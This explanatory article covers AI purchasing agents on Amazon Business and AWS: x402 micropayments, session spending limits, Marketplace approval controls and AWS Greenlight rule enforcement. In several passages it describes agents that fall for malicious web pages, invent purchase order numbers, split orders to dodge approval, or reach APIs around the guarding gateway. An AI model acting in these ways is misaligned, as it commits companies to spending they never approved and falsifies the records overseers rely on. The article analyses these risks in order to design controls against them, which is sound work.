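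Another seller may still have the same wipes, at $14 a tub. If the clinic has set a tolerance of 10%, the highest price it will accept is $9.90, and Amazon rejects the order. Without safeguards, the order could go through at $560 instead of $360. Paying the extra $200 might be the right choice, because running out of wipes could cost the clinic more. But whoever holds the budget should decide, either by setting a higher tolerance for essential items or by answering a question from the agent.

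If nobody has the usual wipes, the agent has to look for a different product. Its search might turn up these:

- A refill pack of the usual wipes, which is fine if the staff have kept the empty tubs.
- A cheaper household brand, which may do for the waiting room but not for an examination table.
- A hospital brand with a different active ingredient. The label may require the surface to stay wet for four minutes, where the usual wipes need one.
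- Bleach wipes, which kill some germs that the usual wipes don't but can damage the clinic's ultrasound probes.

A language model can compare these labels quickly if the listings reproduce them, but the listings don't show which germs the clinic worries about or what its probes can tolerate. The nurse in charge of infection control knows both, and so should decide which products are acceptable. The budget holder then decides how much more the clinic will pay for an acceptable product.

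A clinic can decide before a shortage what its purchasing agent may buy in place of its usual wipes. Amazon Business lets organisations list essential items and steer staff towards preferred products and suppliers. The clinic could give the agent a list of two approved substitutes, each with a maximum price. The agent would order the first one available within its limit, perhaps only ten tubs, to last until the usual wipes are back. If neither were available, it would put the best candidates in a cart and ask a nurse.

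A county clinic may also have to consider its purchasing contract, since public bodies often must buy from suppliers that have won a competitive bid. The National Association of Counties' *Buy Smarter with Amazon Business* (2026) advertises a nationally bid contract with Amazon Business that sets price ceilings in eight categories. The agent would need to check whether the contract covers a substitute before ordering it, even if the price looks good.

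The nurse needs to know about the substitution even when the agent had permission to make it. Otherwise, staff used to one-minute wipes will call in the next patient a minute after wiping the table, when the new product needs three more minutes to work.

Among Amazon's ready-made tools, Alexa for Shopping could help the nurse compare possible substitutes, and the Assistant could show whether the order was still waiting for approval. The clinic's staff or its own agent would have to choose the substitute and place the order.

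### How goods differ from software

On Amazon Business, the price or the stock can change between the search and the order, so an agent needs price limits and a second choice. Software on AWS Marketplace doesn't run out, because a seller can supply one more subscription at almost no cost, and a quote there holds until it expires. The Assistant's savings estimates also depend on the suggested supplier having enough of the item, and Amazon Business warns that they may no longer apply if the company buys from someone else.

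Since December 2025, programs have been able to track packages and receive updates from Amazon. An agent could therefore notice that a clinic's wipes are late and order a few more locally, though the clinic might then receive both orders. A tracking update shows only that the carrier delivered a package. Someone still has to open it, count the tubs and check for cracked lids, so the delivery record that an accounts clerk compares with the invoice still depends on a person. For computers, Amazon Business sells a service that enrols and labels devices before delivery so that they are ready to use, which is closer to installing software.

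Returning goods is usually possible but takes work. A $9 tub ordered by mistake may not be worth 20 minutes of a nurse's time, so it stays in the cupboard. This makes an agent's mistakes hard to count. A company could use Amazon Business's reports on returns and refunds to see how many of its agent's orders were returned, but the true number of mistakes would be higher.

The number of orders makes this worse. A hospital that places 200 small orders a day can't have someone study each one, so it relies partly on tools that look for irregular spending afterwards. PYMNTS reports that finance staff in Spain can receive a weekly email about such spending. These tools should catch an order for 4,000 tubs, but they may miss an agent that pays $14 for $9 wipes in every order for six months, because $14 would have become the usual price. To find the overpayment, the hospital would have to compare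 its prices with other sellers' from time to time, which an agent could do well.

Frequent orders also give an agent more past purchases to learn from and make it easier to test. A company may choose a sign-in service only once in five years, so an agent choosing one has few of the company's past decisions to go on. The clinic buys wipes about once a month, so after a year it has a dozen orders showing what it buys, what it pays and how long delivery takes. Before letting an agent place orders, the clinic can have it prepare the next few for an employee to check.

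## How an agent pays for a service by itself

A clinic that buys wipes on Amazon Business already has an account there, with a payment method and a delivery address. But an agent doing research may need to buy a single answer that costs two cents from a seller its company has never dealt with. AgentCore payments is meant for purchases like this, in which the agent commits its company to the purchase and pays at the same time.

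### Why an ordinary checkout is a poor fit

An investment firm's agent that is evaluating a startup might need to find out how much money a competitor has raised. Shao mentions such an agent as a possible customer for a new data category on AWS Marketplace, where it could get funding data from the company database Crunchbase. A checkout designed for people would require the agent to open an account, confirm an email address, choose a plan and enter a card number, which is reasonable for a year's subscription but too much work for one fact.

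AWS gives the example of an agent that needs a single news article behind a paywall. The publisher would normally want the reader to subscribe, and AWS argues that an agent can't do that by itself. This slightly overstates the problem, since AWS's own Agreements API lets a program start a subscription with a seller on Marketplace. But an agent that subscribed for every article would leave its company with dozens of subscriptions it had used once.

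Card fees are the other obstacle. *Technical deep dive*, an AWS article copied on the website of the Hong Kong college HKU SPACE, gives an example fixed fee of $0.30 per card payment. At that rate, paying for 250 two-cent queries separately would cost $5 for the data and $75 in card fees.

Sellers have long avoided this problem by selling credits in advance or billing monthly. Both work well when a company uses the same data service every day. They work less well when an agent picks its sellers as it goes, because a developer must then set up and manage billing with each one, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* points out.

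### An x402 payment step by step

x402 takes its name from a status code in HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers use to communicate. A server sends a three-digit code with every reply. The best known is 404, for a page that doesn't exist. Code 402 means "Payment Required", and websites hardly used it until x402 gave it a purpose.

If the data service charges two cents for a company's funding history, the purchase goes like this:

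1. **Request.** The agent asks the service for the funding history, as it would ask for any web page.
2. **Reply with terms.** The service sends back code 402 and its terms instead of the data. In the version AWS offers to website owners, the terms include the price, the blockchains on which the seller accepts payment, the seller's wallet address and a time limit, according to the cryptocurrency news site The Defiant. A blockchain is a shared ledger of transfers that anyone can inspect.
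3. **Payment.** The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to transfer two cents to the seller. The money is usually USDC, a stablecoin that follows the US dollar.
4. **Proof.** The agent repeats its request and attaches proof of the payment. A company called a facilitator, often Coinbase, checks the authorisation, records the transfer on the blockchain and pays the network's fee.
5. **Delivery.** The service sends code 200, which means success, together with the funding history.

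The agent doesn't need an account with the seller, and the seller doesn't need to know who owns the agent or trust the buyer to pay later. The buyer has less protection, because the agent pays before it sees the data. If the funding history turns out to be two years old, the facilitator won't return the money, since it only passes the payment on.

When an agent pays through x402, the blockchain records that one wallet sent, for example, two cents to another. Nothing on the blockchain marks the transfer as an x402 purchase, according to Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*. The company therefore needs its own logs to find out what the agent asked for and why, although AWS says every x402 transaction leaves "a full audit trail by design" on the blockchain.

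### Paying up to a ceiling

A fixed price works for a funding history, which costs the seller about the same to provide each time. It works less well when an agent pays another company's language model to summarise documents, because nobody knows how long the answer will be until the model has written it. The seller would have to overcharge for short answers or lose money on long ones.

For such cases, x402 has the "upto" scheme, in which the agent authorises a maximum and the seller charges for actual use at the end of the call. If the agent authorises up to ten cents and the summary uses 3.4 cents' worth of computing, the seller charges 3.4 cents. The original scheme, "exact", uses a fixed price. Coinbase's facilitator handles both schemes for AWS customers, according to Coinbase's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

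The seller also measures the use, so a dishonest or badly programmed service could charge the full ten cents every time. A developer should set the ceiling near the highest plausible cost and occasionally compare the charges with the length of the answers.

Few sellers had tried the scheme by June 2026, when Ling and colleagues examined Coinbase's catalogue of x402 services. Of the 259 listings that offered it, 185 came from a single address that had never received a payment. The eleven addresses behind these listings had earned at most $1,041 in total, including their fixed-price sales. AWS added support for the scheme in August, so use may have grown since.

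### Wallets, sessions and logs

A developer could build all of this without AWS, but AgentCore payments saves the work of connecting a wallet, following the protocol and controlling the agent's spending.

The developer first connects a wallet from Coinbase or from Stripe's subsidiary Privy. The user then adds money by card or in USDC and gives the agent permission to spend it, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available*. A $50 card top-up incurs the fixed card fee once instead of on every query.

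AWS stores the wallet credentials separately and uses short-lived tokens to request payments, so the agent never has access to the credentials. A malicious web page therefore can't trick the agent into revealing them, though it might still trick the agent into buying something.

Each payment takes place within a payment session, which has a time limit and usually a spending limit. The sample code in AWS's *Create a payment session* allows $100 over 60 minutes. According to AWS's *CreatePaymentSession*, the time limit must be between 15 minutes and eight hours, but the spending limit is optional. If a developer leaves it out, the session has no spending limit of its own.

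When a seller requests payment, AgentCore payments compares the price with what is left of the session's budget. If enough is left, it sends the payment to the wallet for signing. Otherwise it rejects the payment, whatever the agent's reasons for the purchase. A failed signing doesn't reduce the budget.

This check runs in ordinary software outside the language model. A developer could instead write "don't spend more than $5" in the agent's instructions, but the limit would hold only if the model kept track of it, added up its spending correctly and wasn't persuaded to ignore it. AWS says, for example, that an agent may mistake a seller's reply for permission to spend, or pay twice because it unexpectedly repeated a request. A $5 session limit caps the loss from either mistake at $5.

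The check covers only the amount. The command that creates a session has no setting for which sellers the agent may use or what it may pay for one item, so a single worthless $5 report would pass. AWS's announcement doesn't explain how a session counts an "upto" payment. If the session sets aside the full ten-cent maximum for each call and doesn't release what is left, a $5 session would end after 50 calls, even if each call cost only three cents.

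Developers can narrow the choice of sellers in AgentCore Gateway, the component that connects an agent to outside services. The gateway also gives agents access to Coinbase's catalogue, the x402 Bazaar, which AWS said in May had more than 10,000 services. Ling and colleagues found over 25,000 listings that accepted payment on Base, the blockchain they studied, but only 811 different payment recipients. Two producers of near-identical listings accounted for 77% of the listings. When the researchers sent one request to each of the catalogue's 910 hosts, only 474 replied with a request for payment. In August, AWS replaced the full catalogue with a list of services selected partly by how complete their descriptions were and whether they were available.

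AgentCore payments sends records of each payment to CloudWatch, AWS's logging service, and shows success rates and average payment sizes on a dashboard. A developer can also look up how much of a session's budget remains. Naming the agent is optional when a session is created, but a company should do it because finance staff may need to trace thousands of tiny payments to the agent that made them.

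### Buying from AWS Marketplace

Until November, an agent using AgentCore payments paid from a wallet. At re:Invent 2026, AWS added a way to charge some purchases to the customer's existing AWS bill.

The developer sets up one connector in AgentCore Gateway, which lets the agent find products on AWS Marketplace, and another in AgentCore payments, which lets it buy them through x402. According to Haranas, the connectors cover software, APIs, data and content, but only from sellers that have prepared their products for x402. Longer contracts with negotiated terms still go through the ordinary Marketplace process.

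A seller has to register with AWS Marketplace, pass the same review as other sellers and add AWS's x402 software kit to its product. On the open web, anyone with a wallet and a web server can sell through x402, so the review gives the buyer some assurance that the seller exists and that AWS knows who it is, though it can't guarantee that each answer will be correct. The extra work will keep out some small sellers, at least at first, and those are the sellers a company is least likely to have an account with already.

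For the finance department, being billed through AWS is a bigger change than the choice of products. A wallet payment takes seconds, and the only invoice the company might see is for topping up the wallet. A Marketplace purchase appears on a bill that somebody already checks and falls under the company's existing billing controls and budgets. The company pays for the two-cent query later, as it does for other Marketplace products. Haranas doesn't explain whether the purchase still involves a stablecoin payment.

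Coinbase sells its wallet service for AgentCore through AWS Marketplace, so a customer's AWS bill could already include charges for using agents' wallets. The bill doesn't include what the agents buy with them.

AgentCore payments has been generally available since 18 August, which means that AWS considers it ready for companies' everyday operations. The "upto" scheme and support for the Machine Payment Protocol, a competing standard from Stripe and the payments company Tempo, became available the same day. Haranas writes that agents can "now" buy selected products through the Marketplace connectors, but doesn't say whether AWS considers the connectors a preview or a finished product. A company that wants to rely on them should ask AWS, which warned during the preview of AgentCore payments that features might still change.

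### Why a session limit is not a monthly budget

Suppose the investment firm gives its agent a payment session with a $5 spending limit, and each funding history costs $0.02. The agent can buy 250 histories, and AgentCore payments blocks the 251st purchase.

Suppose ten analysts each ask an agent to evaluate a different startup. Each agent has its own session with a $5 limit, and no session counts what the others have spent. The firm can therefore spend up to $50, even though every session works correctly and nobody set a limit above $5.

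Sessions can also follow one another. At one call per second, an agent uses up its $5 in a little over four minutes, and the developer's program can open another session straight away. Even if the program waits for each session to expire, and chooses the longest expiry time of eight hours, it can open three a day. The possible spending then grows quickly:

| Sessions, each with a $5 maximum | Most the firm can spend |
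|---|---|
| One session | $5 |
| Ten sessions at once | $50 |
| One at a time, three a day for 30 days | $450 |
| Ten at a time, three rounds a day for 30 days | $4,500 |

AWS's command-line tool has an option that automatically creates a session, or reuses an existing one, with a default spending limit. This is convenient for a developer testing an agent. In regular use, however, a decision somebody made once about a single session can apply hundreds of times, and an employee might not notice the 900 sessions in the last row being opened.

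A monthly budget needs a running total of all the agents' spending that carries over from one session to the next. With a wallet, the firm can approximate this by adding $200 on the first of the month and sharing the wallet among all ten agents. When the $200 is gone, they stop, however many sessions are open. But one agent stuck in a loop across several sessions could use up the money the other nine need.

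Purchases on the AWS bill presumably have no built-in limit, because there is no prepaid balance to run out. The firm then has to rely on company-wide budgets and approval rules to control spending.

The session limit is still useful because it immediately limits the loss from a mistake within one task. With only a monthly budget of $200, a faulty agent could spend the whole amount on its first morning. The firm needs both limits, with the session limit set to suit the task. If an evaluation normally takes 40 queries, $1 is enough and leaves room for a few repeats, whereas AWS's sample limit of $100 would allow 5,000 queries.

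### How much agents have bought

Bill Fitzgerald, a vice president at Vanta, told Shao that he expects agents to make more small, high-volume purchases entirely on their own. x402 is designed for such purchases. Its payments are recorded on public blockchains, so outsiders can count them.

Ling and colleagues found 136.7 million x402 payments on Base between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total, or about 32 cents each on average. They then tried to separate real purchases from payments that operators had made to themselves. This is difficult because the usual signs of fake trading, such as identical amounts at regular intervals, would also be expected from an agent making real purchases of two-cent queries.

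They therefore followed the money. In a real purchase, it should reach somebody else. They traced who had funded each paying wallet and where the recipient sent the money afterwards, and sorted the payments into three groups:

| Group | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group of wallets | 21% | $23.9 million |
| Internal: payer and recipient belonged to the same linked group | 64% | $7.4 million |
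| Unattributed: the money went outside any group they could identify | 15% | $12.8 million |

In November 2025, three wallets sent themselves about 27 million payments and then stopped within two seconds of one another. An operator called lnpay gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's own collecting wallet, which returned 98% of the money to the original funder. Such activity inflates the total number of payments and costs the operator almost nothing, because facilitators pay the network fees, which were about a quarter of a cent per payment.

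Only $187,861 can be shown to have gone from outside buyers to services listed in Coinbase's catalogue. Amazon Business sells that much in under two minutes. Real purchases could total much more, because the catalogue leaves out private services and some internal payments may come from real customers whose wallets one company manages. Ling and colleagues put the upper limit at $20.3 million.

The true figure is probably nearer the bottom of that range. The researchers also trained statistical models to recognise artificial behaviour, which flagged 88% of the payers in the unattributed group. They caution that the models were trained on human judgements, which may mistake ordinary agents for fake ones. But even in the catalogue, where sellers are trying to attract agents, the median seller that had received any payment had earned only $3.96 in total.

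A later update to *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) gives a similar impression from a narrower count, which covers payments through one x402 settlement program on Base up to 1 September 2026. It found 432,913 payments worth $130,171, from 7,079 payers to 1,341 recipients. Most of the money moved in circular transfers on a single day. Payments totalled about $108,700 in December 2025 and $326 in March 2026. The study describes the system as operational but "economically negligible".

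Neither study shows how much AWS customers spend. Ling and colleagues' data include less than seven weeks of the AgentCore preview and end before its general release. AWS names several companies that use the service, including Anchor Browser, whose customers' agents can pay for articles behind paywalls, and Travala, which lets people book hotels through an AI assistant. AWS doesn't give the number or total value of payments for any of them. If purchases through the Marketplace connectors go straight onto the AWS bill without a stablecoin transfer, researchers won't be able to count them on a blockchain, and only AWS will have the figures.

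## How a company sets budgets, rules and approvals

A $5 limit on a payment session caps what an agent can spend, but the agent could still spend the $5 on something useless or forbidden. A company that lets agents buy also has to decide which products they may buy, who or what may do the buying, which purchases need a person's approval, and what record to keep. AWS Marketplace has at least one feature for each of these five controls, including the spending limit. Some of the features block a purchase and others only report it, so a company that confuses them may think it has set a limit when it has only set up an email alert.

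### The five controls

| Control | AWS Marketplace feature | What happens to a purchase outside the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Which products | Private Marketplace | AWS blocks it |
| Who or what may buy | Identity permissions on the Agreements API | AWS blocks it |
| How much | AWS Budgets | It goes through, and AWS sends an alert |
| Which purchases need a person | Buying policies, with approval by email | It waits for an approver |
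| What record | Mandatory purchase orders | AWS blocks it if the number is missing |
| What record | CloudTrail, AWS's activity log | It goes through, and AWS records it |

Private Marketplace is a company's own version of the store, with only the products its administrator has approved. It dates from 2018, long before companies wanted AI agents to use it. AWS advises procurement teams to do their own review before the administrator adds a product, and to separate products with standard public terms from those that need a negotiated offer. The approval covers the product but not the size of the order, so once a sign-in service is in the catalogue, this control treats an order for 10,000 users the same as an order for 10.

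Identity permissions apply to one person or program at a time. A company can withhold an agent's permission to accept quotes, and it can also restrict the agent to a list of products. AWS suggests using such a list to limit buyers to approved AI models. For example, employees might choose from 200 products in the Private Marketplace while an agent chooses from 12. The conditions in AWS's guide cover the product, the type of agreement and the company's role in it, but not the price, so they can't set a spending limit such as $500.

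Shao wrote that companies can give agents a budget, which can mean either an alert or a spending limit. AWS Budgets tracks Marketplace costs and sends an alert when they pass a chosen amount, but the agent carries on unless the company connects the alert to something that stops it. The session limit in AgentCore payments blocks payments, but only for purchases made through x402. If an agent buys a year's contract through the Agreements API, the alert comes only after the agent has committed the company.

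Buying policies, the newest of these features, are approval rules that let some purchases through automatically and send the rest to a person. AWS's short description doesn't list which conditions a policy can check, so a company should find out whether it can set different rules for agents and employees. Amazon Business also has a feature called buying policies, but according to its *Buying Policies and Approvals*, these steer buyers towards preferred products and sellers, and a separate feature handles approvals.

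On 17 December 2025, AWS (2025) announced that administrators could block subscriptions that lack a purchase order number. The requirement can cover every purchase, or only private or public offers, or only contracts or pay-as-you-go products. AWS argues that this makes staff get internal approval before they subscribe, but it does so only if the number is real. *Configuring organizational procurement settings*, also from AWS, advises telling users to check the number in the company's own procurement system, which implies that the store accepts whatever they type.

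An AI agent that gets an error about a missing number may make one up in the right format, because language models are good at filling in blanks. Unlike an employee who types "123", it may do this without intending to cheat. The company's purchasing program should therefore fetch the number from the procurement system instead of relying on the agent to supply it.

The requirement doesn't apply to AI models that customers buy through the console of Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running such models. If the company requires numbers for pay-as-you-go public offers, staff can't subscribe from other AWS consoles that lack a field for them and have to use the Marketplace instead.

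CloudTrail records every purchase an agent starts but can't stop one. If ten agents share one identity, the log may not show which of them bought the software, so each agent should have its own. AWS also emails a notice of each accepted offer to the address on the company's AWS account (AWS, 2026). In a large company, the budget holder may well never see that mailbox.

### Approving and buying without an AWS account

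AWS's November launches included two ways to use the store without an AWS account, one for approvers and one for buyers.

An approver receives the request by email, confirms her identity with a one-time passcode and approves it in her browser, so a finance controller no longer has to ask an engineer to do it for her. According to AWS, this process works for budget holders, legal teams and heads of business units.

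Large companies often run their purchasing through the procurement systems Coupa or SAP Ariba. Their staff can buy from AWS Marketplace inside those systems with their ordinary corporate login. AWS says a company can set its controls once and have them apply to purchases "wherever they start".

Engineers usually still control an agent's identity permissions. If the engineer who builds an agent can also widen its permissions, the agent may be able to make purchases that the finance controller's policy forbids. Separation of duties would require a second person to approve any change to what an agent may buy.

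Express checkout lets customers in the United States buy selected software with an email address or social login and a credit card. Haranas gives the example of a restaurant buying scheduling software. Joshua Bushman of the technology supplier World Wide Technology told him the change is "probably going to be huge" for small and medium-sized businesses.

A restaurant owner who uses express checkout bypasses nobody, because the owner is the requester, the budget holder and the finance controller. In a large company, different people hold these roles, and an employee could use express checkout to get round the rules. Private Marketplace, identity permissions and AWS Budgets all work through the company's AWS accounts, so they presumably don't apply to a purchase on an employee's card. The company would learn of the purchase from the card statement. Companies have had this problem with corporate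 cards for decades, and the usual remedy is to refuse to reimburse software that staff bought outside the approved channel.

### Which purchases need no person

Yanchyshyn's remark that agents may buy some categories "100% independently" and Chen's that checkout ends "with a human confirmation" are both correct, because they apply to different ways of buying.

| Way of buying | Must a person accept each purchase? |
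|---|---|
| Agent Mode checkout | Yes |
| x402 through AgentCore payments | No, within the spending limit |
| The company's own program, through the Agreements API | Only if the company requires it |

Chen was describing Agent Mode. AWS confirms that a person must accept the purchase before it is complete, and mentions no way to turn this off. For x402, AWS lists spending limits and an audit log but no confirmation step. Its access guide for the Agreements API doesn't describe one either. AWS wrote that guide before the November launches, so the API's behaviour may have changed, and a company should test it with a free product before relying on it.

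Shao's article doesn't connect Yanchyshyn's remark to any one of these routes. But the agent in his example picks a sign-in service and starts the trial while nobody is watching. It can't be using Agent Mode's checkout, where it would have to stop and wait, so it must be using the Agreements API, or x402 if the vendor sells that way.

Some of the confusion comes from mixing up confirmation, where the person buying accepts the purchase, with approval, where somebody else, such as the budget holder, allows it. A buying policy can remove the need for approval of a $50 tool, but a product manager who buys the tool in Agent Mode still has to confirm the purchase. "Pre-authorised" can therefore mean either that no human checks the purchase or that only the person buying does.

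Agent Mode also needs a person's approval to install a product. For now it can install only some of the products that come as a ready-made server image. Before it changes anything, the buyer must confirm a plan that lists the resources, any security problems and the expected monthly cost.

Pre-authorisation is older than AI agents. In May 2022, according to the revision history of AWS's buyer guide, the store began automatically approving some purchases for companies that buy through a procurement system. These were free products and products for which the customer already had a licence, so they cost nothing in the store. Yanchyshyn wants companies to extend pre-authorisation to purchases that cost money, but he told Shao that the buyer is responsible for setting the guardrails and that "if they want a human handoff on everything, fine."

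### A sample policy and six requests

The following policy is an illustration, not an AWS template. It is about as long as a busy finance department might write.

1. Agents may buy only products in the company's Private Marketplace.
2. An agent may make a purchase by itself if it costs $500 or less in the first calendar month and the company can cancel at any time.
3. The budget holder approves every other purchase.
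4. The company's purchasing program refuses any purchase that would take a department's agents above $1,000 in a calendar month. AWS Budgets alerts the budget holder when their bill reaches $800.
5. Security staff approve any product that will handle customer data, whatever it costs.
6. Every purchase has a purchase order number, and the log names the agent and the task.

Suppose that six requests reach the company, each from a department whose agents have bought nothing else that month:

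| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| A 14-day free trial from 1 June of a tool that then costs $30 a day | Missed in June, reported in late July |
| Software on one server at $147.60 a month, which grows to seven servers | Reported, not stopped |
| 60 seats at $20 a month, which the agent orders in three lots of 20 | The program refuses the third lot |
| A $6,000 annual contract that renews automatically | Missed |
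| The same $300 tool, bought by the agents of two departments | Missed |
| A $20-a-month tool that transcribes customers' support calls | Sent to security staff, if the request mentions the calls |

The trial, the server software and the renewal all get past the policy because it checks purchases only when an agent makes them, and all three cost more later without a new purchase.

The trial is free for two weeks and then costs $480 for the other 16 days of June, just within the agent's limit. The bill for July reaches $800 on the 27th, and the budget holder gets an alert. By then the company has spent $1,290 on a tool that would have needed her approval if the agent had asked for a full month. The policy should judge a trial by the price of a full month of the paid plan. The agent could also cancel on the thirteenth day unless somebody has said to keep the tool.

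The server price is AWS's own example of a usage charge. The seller's software costs 12 cents an hour and the server 8.5 cents, which comes to $147.60 over 720 hours. Five servers cost $738 a month and cause no alert. Six cost $885.60, so the alert arrives near the end of the month, and seven exceed the $1,000 limit. The purchasing program can't block the seventh, because starting another server isn't a purchase. The company might not want it blocked anyway. If the software runs a shop's website, shutting down a server the week before Christmas could cost far more than $147.60. An alert is the right response here, provided somebody reads it and can act on it.

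Employees have long split orders to avoid approvals, and an agent might do the same just to complete its task. Suppose it is told to get 60 people working today, but orders above $500 must wait for a budget holder who is away. It may place three orders for 20 seats each instead. A limit on the monthly total would stop the third order, but 40 people would already have seats. If that limit counts only new purchases, the agent could order the last 20 seats on the first of the next month. The company should therefore also count the future cost of existing subscriptions, or add up all orders for the same product over a longer period, such as 90 days.

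In the fourth request, a budget holder approved the original contract, perhaps without noticing the renewal setting. A year later the contract renews for another $6,000 without any action by an agent or employee. An agent could list the contracts that will renew in the next 60 days, with figures on how much staff use each one, and ask the budget holder about them. This is safer than turning off automatic renewal everywhere, which would prevent unwanted renewals but would leave customers unable to log in if someone forgot to renew the contract for a sign-in service.

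Until February 2026, an AWS Marketplace account could hold only one agreement for a product, which would have incidentally prevented some duplicate purchases. AWS (2026) then allowed several at once, so that different teams could buy the same product from a shared account. This is useful when two departments want separate bills, but it also makes it easier to split an order. To avoid paying twice, an agent with permission can search the company's existing agreements before it buys. AWS also has a feature for sharing licences between a company's accounts.

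Rules based on price can miss risky purchases. The transcription tool, at $20 a month, is the cheapest request on the list and probably the riskiest. AWS can't tell from an order what the company will later upload, so rule 5 depends on the requester to disclose it. Even if security staff have put the tool in the Private Marketplace, they may have been thinking of recordings of public webinars rather than support calls. The company can get more protection by controlling access to the data, because an agent that can't access the support calls can't send them to anybody.

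A better policy would be longer, and somebody would have to check that its parts fit together.

### AWS Greenlight

AWS Greenlight, which AWS released in preview on 1 December 2026, is meant to do that checking. It turns a company's instructions into formal rules, looks for faults in them, and then applies them to everything an agent tries to do through the connections that Greenlight guards. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, describes how it works:

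1. Greenlight starts by denying the agent access to every tool and network destination, and the company chooses which ones to allow.
2. The company selects documents such as its procedures and security standards, and perhaps logs of what the agent has done before. A language model drafts rules from them.
3. Greenlight checks the draft for conflicting rules and for ways the agent could reach something it shouldn't.
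4. The company sees which situations and which past actions a rule would have blocked, and approves it or changes it.
5. Greenlight sends the approved rules to AgentCore Gateway, or to an open-source program called Strands Box that isolates agents from other systems. There, ordinary software checks each action before it happens.

The agent cannot see or change the rules, according to *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026). If a malicious web page causes the agent to attempt a forbidden purchase, the purchase still fails.

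The third step uses automated reasoning, which means working out by mathematical logic whether a statement follows from a set of rules and facts. AWS has used it for over a decade, for example to check whether outsiders can reach a customer's stored files. For purchasing, a company might write: "No agent may accept a contract of a year or more before the budget holder approves it." The formal version would be something like this:

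*In every possible sequence of actions, for every acceptance A: if the contract in A lasts at least 12 months, then an approval of the same quote by the budget holder comes before A.*

An agent that obeys the rules in 50 tested sequences of commands might still break them in the next one. A proof covers every sequence the rules allow, including ones nobody has thought of. The proof might fail, for instance, because the company wrote its rules only for new contracts, when the command that requests a new agreement can also request a change to an existing one. An agent could then request a one-month agreement and later extend it to a year.

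Two rules can also conflict. Suppose one rule requires agents to renew security software before it expires, and another forbids them to spend over $500 without approval. If a renewal costs $600 and the budget holder is on holiday, the agent can't obey both. It is better to discover this conflict through Greenlight months before the software expires.

AWS already had a feature, Policy in AgentCore, that checks an agent's actions from outside by comparing each request with written rules before the agent can use a tool. In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), an article from the Chinese trade press, the analyst Frank Dickson says that Greenlight also searches every sequence in which an agent could use its tools, allows rules that depend on what has already happened in the task, and finds permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. An example of such a combination would be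 permission to place orders and permission to edit the list of approvers.

A company needs rules that depend on earlier actions to guard against split orders, as long as the three orders belong to one task. AWS has also published Dogwood, an open-source language for writing rules about sequences of actions, including limits on total spending.

### What the proof guarantees

Preethi C N, who runs AgentCore at AWS, told Millward that Greenlight gives "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent enforcement". That is a reasonable description of how a rule is enforced once it is in place, but the rule may not be the one the company needed.

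Mathematics can prove that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right, as Dickson puts it in the CBINEWS article. Suppose the finance department wanted agents to spend at most $500 a month on any product, but approved a rule that limits them to $500 per purchase. Greenlight could prove that no agent will ever make a purchase above $500, but three orders of $400 for the same product in the same month would still go through.

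The company could notice the mistake in the step 4 preview. If someone looks at last month's purchases and sees that the new rule would have allowed all three $400 orders, she may realise what is wrong. But she has to know that the orders were a problem, and the preview doesn't draw attention to them because it highlights the purchases a rule would block.

Even for a rule that says what the company meant, the proof rests on assumptions. Dickson praises AWS for listing them in its documentation, and several matter for purchasing:

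- Greenlight believes what its tools report. A rule about the total cost of a contract can't work if the quote leaves out the usage charge, as in the quote from AWS's documentation whose second charge has no amount.
- It doesn't know who the budget holder is unless a rule or a tool provides the name.
- A rule that covers one spelling of a value doesn't cover another, so a ban on "Acme" may not stop an order from "Acme Inc."
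- The analysis covers the gateway the company has named. It doesn't show that the agent has no other way out.

An agent that holds its own AWS credentials might send a purchase command straight to the Agreements API, bypassing the gateway and therefore Greenlight. AWS hasn't described any link between Greenlight and the Marketplace's buying policies. To use Greenlight for purchasing, a company would have to put its purchase commands behind the gateway and make sure the agent has no credentials for them outside it.

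Some checks also neither prove nor disprove that a rule holds. A cautious company would test those rules using conventional methods.

Turning plain language into logic is probably the hardest part. Many purchasing policies use phrases like "good value" and "only when necessary", which are harder to translate than "at most $500". AWS sells a related product that checks a chatbot's answers against formal rules. In June it added a tool for customers whose sentences the product often flagged as ambiguous, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). Shashi Bellamkonda, an Info-Tech analyst also quoted by CBINEWS, points out that security, legal and finance staff must first agree on the rules and then state them precisely enough for software to apply.

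AWS promises that customers can write the rules in plain language without knowing any logic. But at the same conference, its chief executive, Matt Garman, told consultancies that customers "need your help" to put the tools in place. Consultancies sell that help, but he is probably right, because much of a company's real policy consists of exceptions that only a few long-serving employees remember.

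### Limits in advance or approval case by case

Garman's argument for Greenlight is also an argument against having people check every step. He said an agent that makes a mistake in 0.1% of steps will complete 1,000 steps without one only about 35% of the time (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*). The figure is closer to 37% if the mistakes are independent. No budget holder is going to read 1,000 steps. But Greenlight prevents only the mistakes that break a rule. It wouldn't stop an agent from picking the worse of two permitted sign-in services, though a person who knew the product might notice the mistake.

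A person can also use information that nobody thought to put into a rule. The budget holder may know that the department will close in March, or have just read that the vendor lost its customers' passwords. Her approval is useful as long as she thinks about the request.

Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, describes the usual complaint about human review, which is that agents spend their time waiting for people. It is worse when reviewers stop reading carefully, because that is harder to see. Bellamkonda says that people who approve actions one by one start to miss things over time. If reading a request properly takes three minutes, 60 requests a day take three hours. A budget holder with other work will soon approve most of them from the subject line, but everybody will believe that the company has a working control because the log will show 60 human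 approvals.

Approval by email may make this more likely. An approver who can respond from her phone between meetings will answer sooner than one who has to log in to an unfamiliar system, but she may also read less. The one-time passcode proves that the right person approved the purchase, but it doesn't show whether she opened the contract.

A company can test whether its approvers read requests by including a few they should refuse, such as a second subscription to a tool the department already has. Many companies test their staff with fake phishing emails in much the same way. If a budget holder has approved all of the last 300 requests, the company can use this test to find out whether she has stopped reading them. The requests may also all have been fine, in which case a rule set in advance could have approved them.

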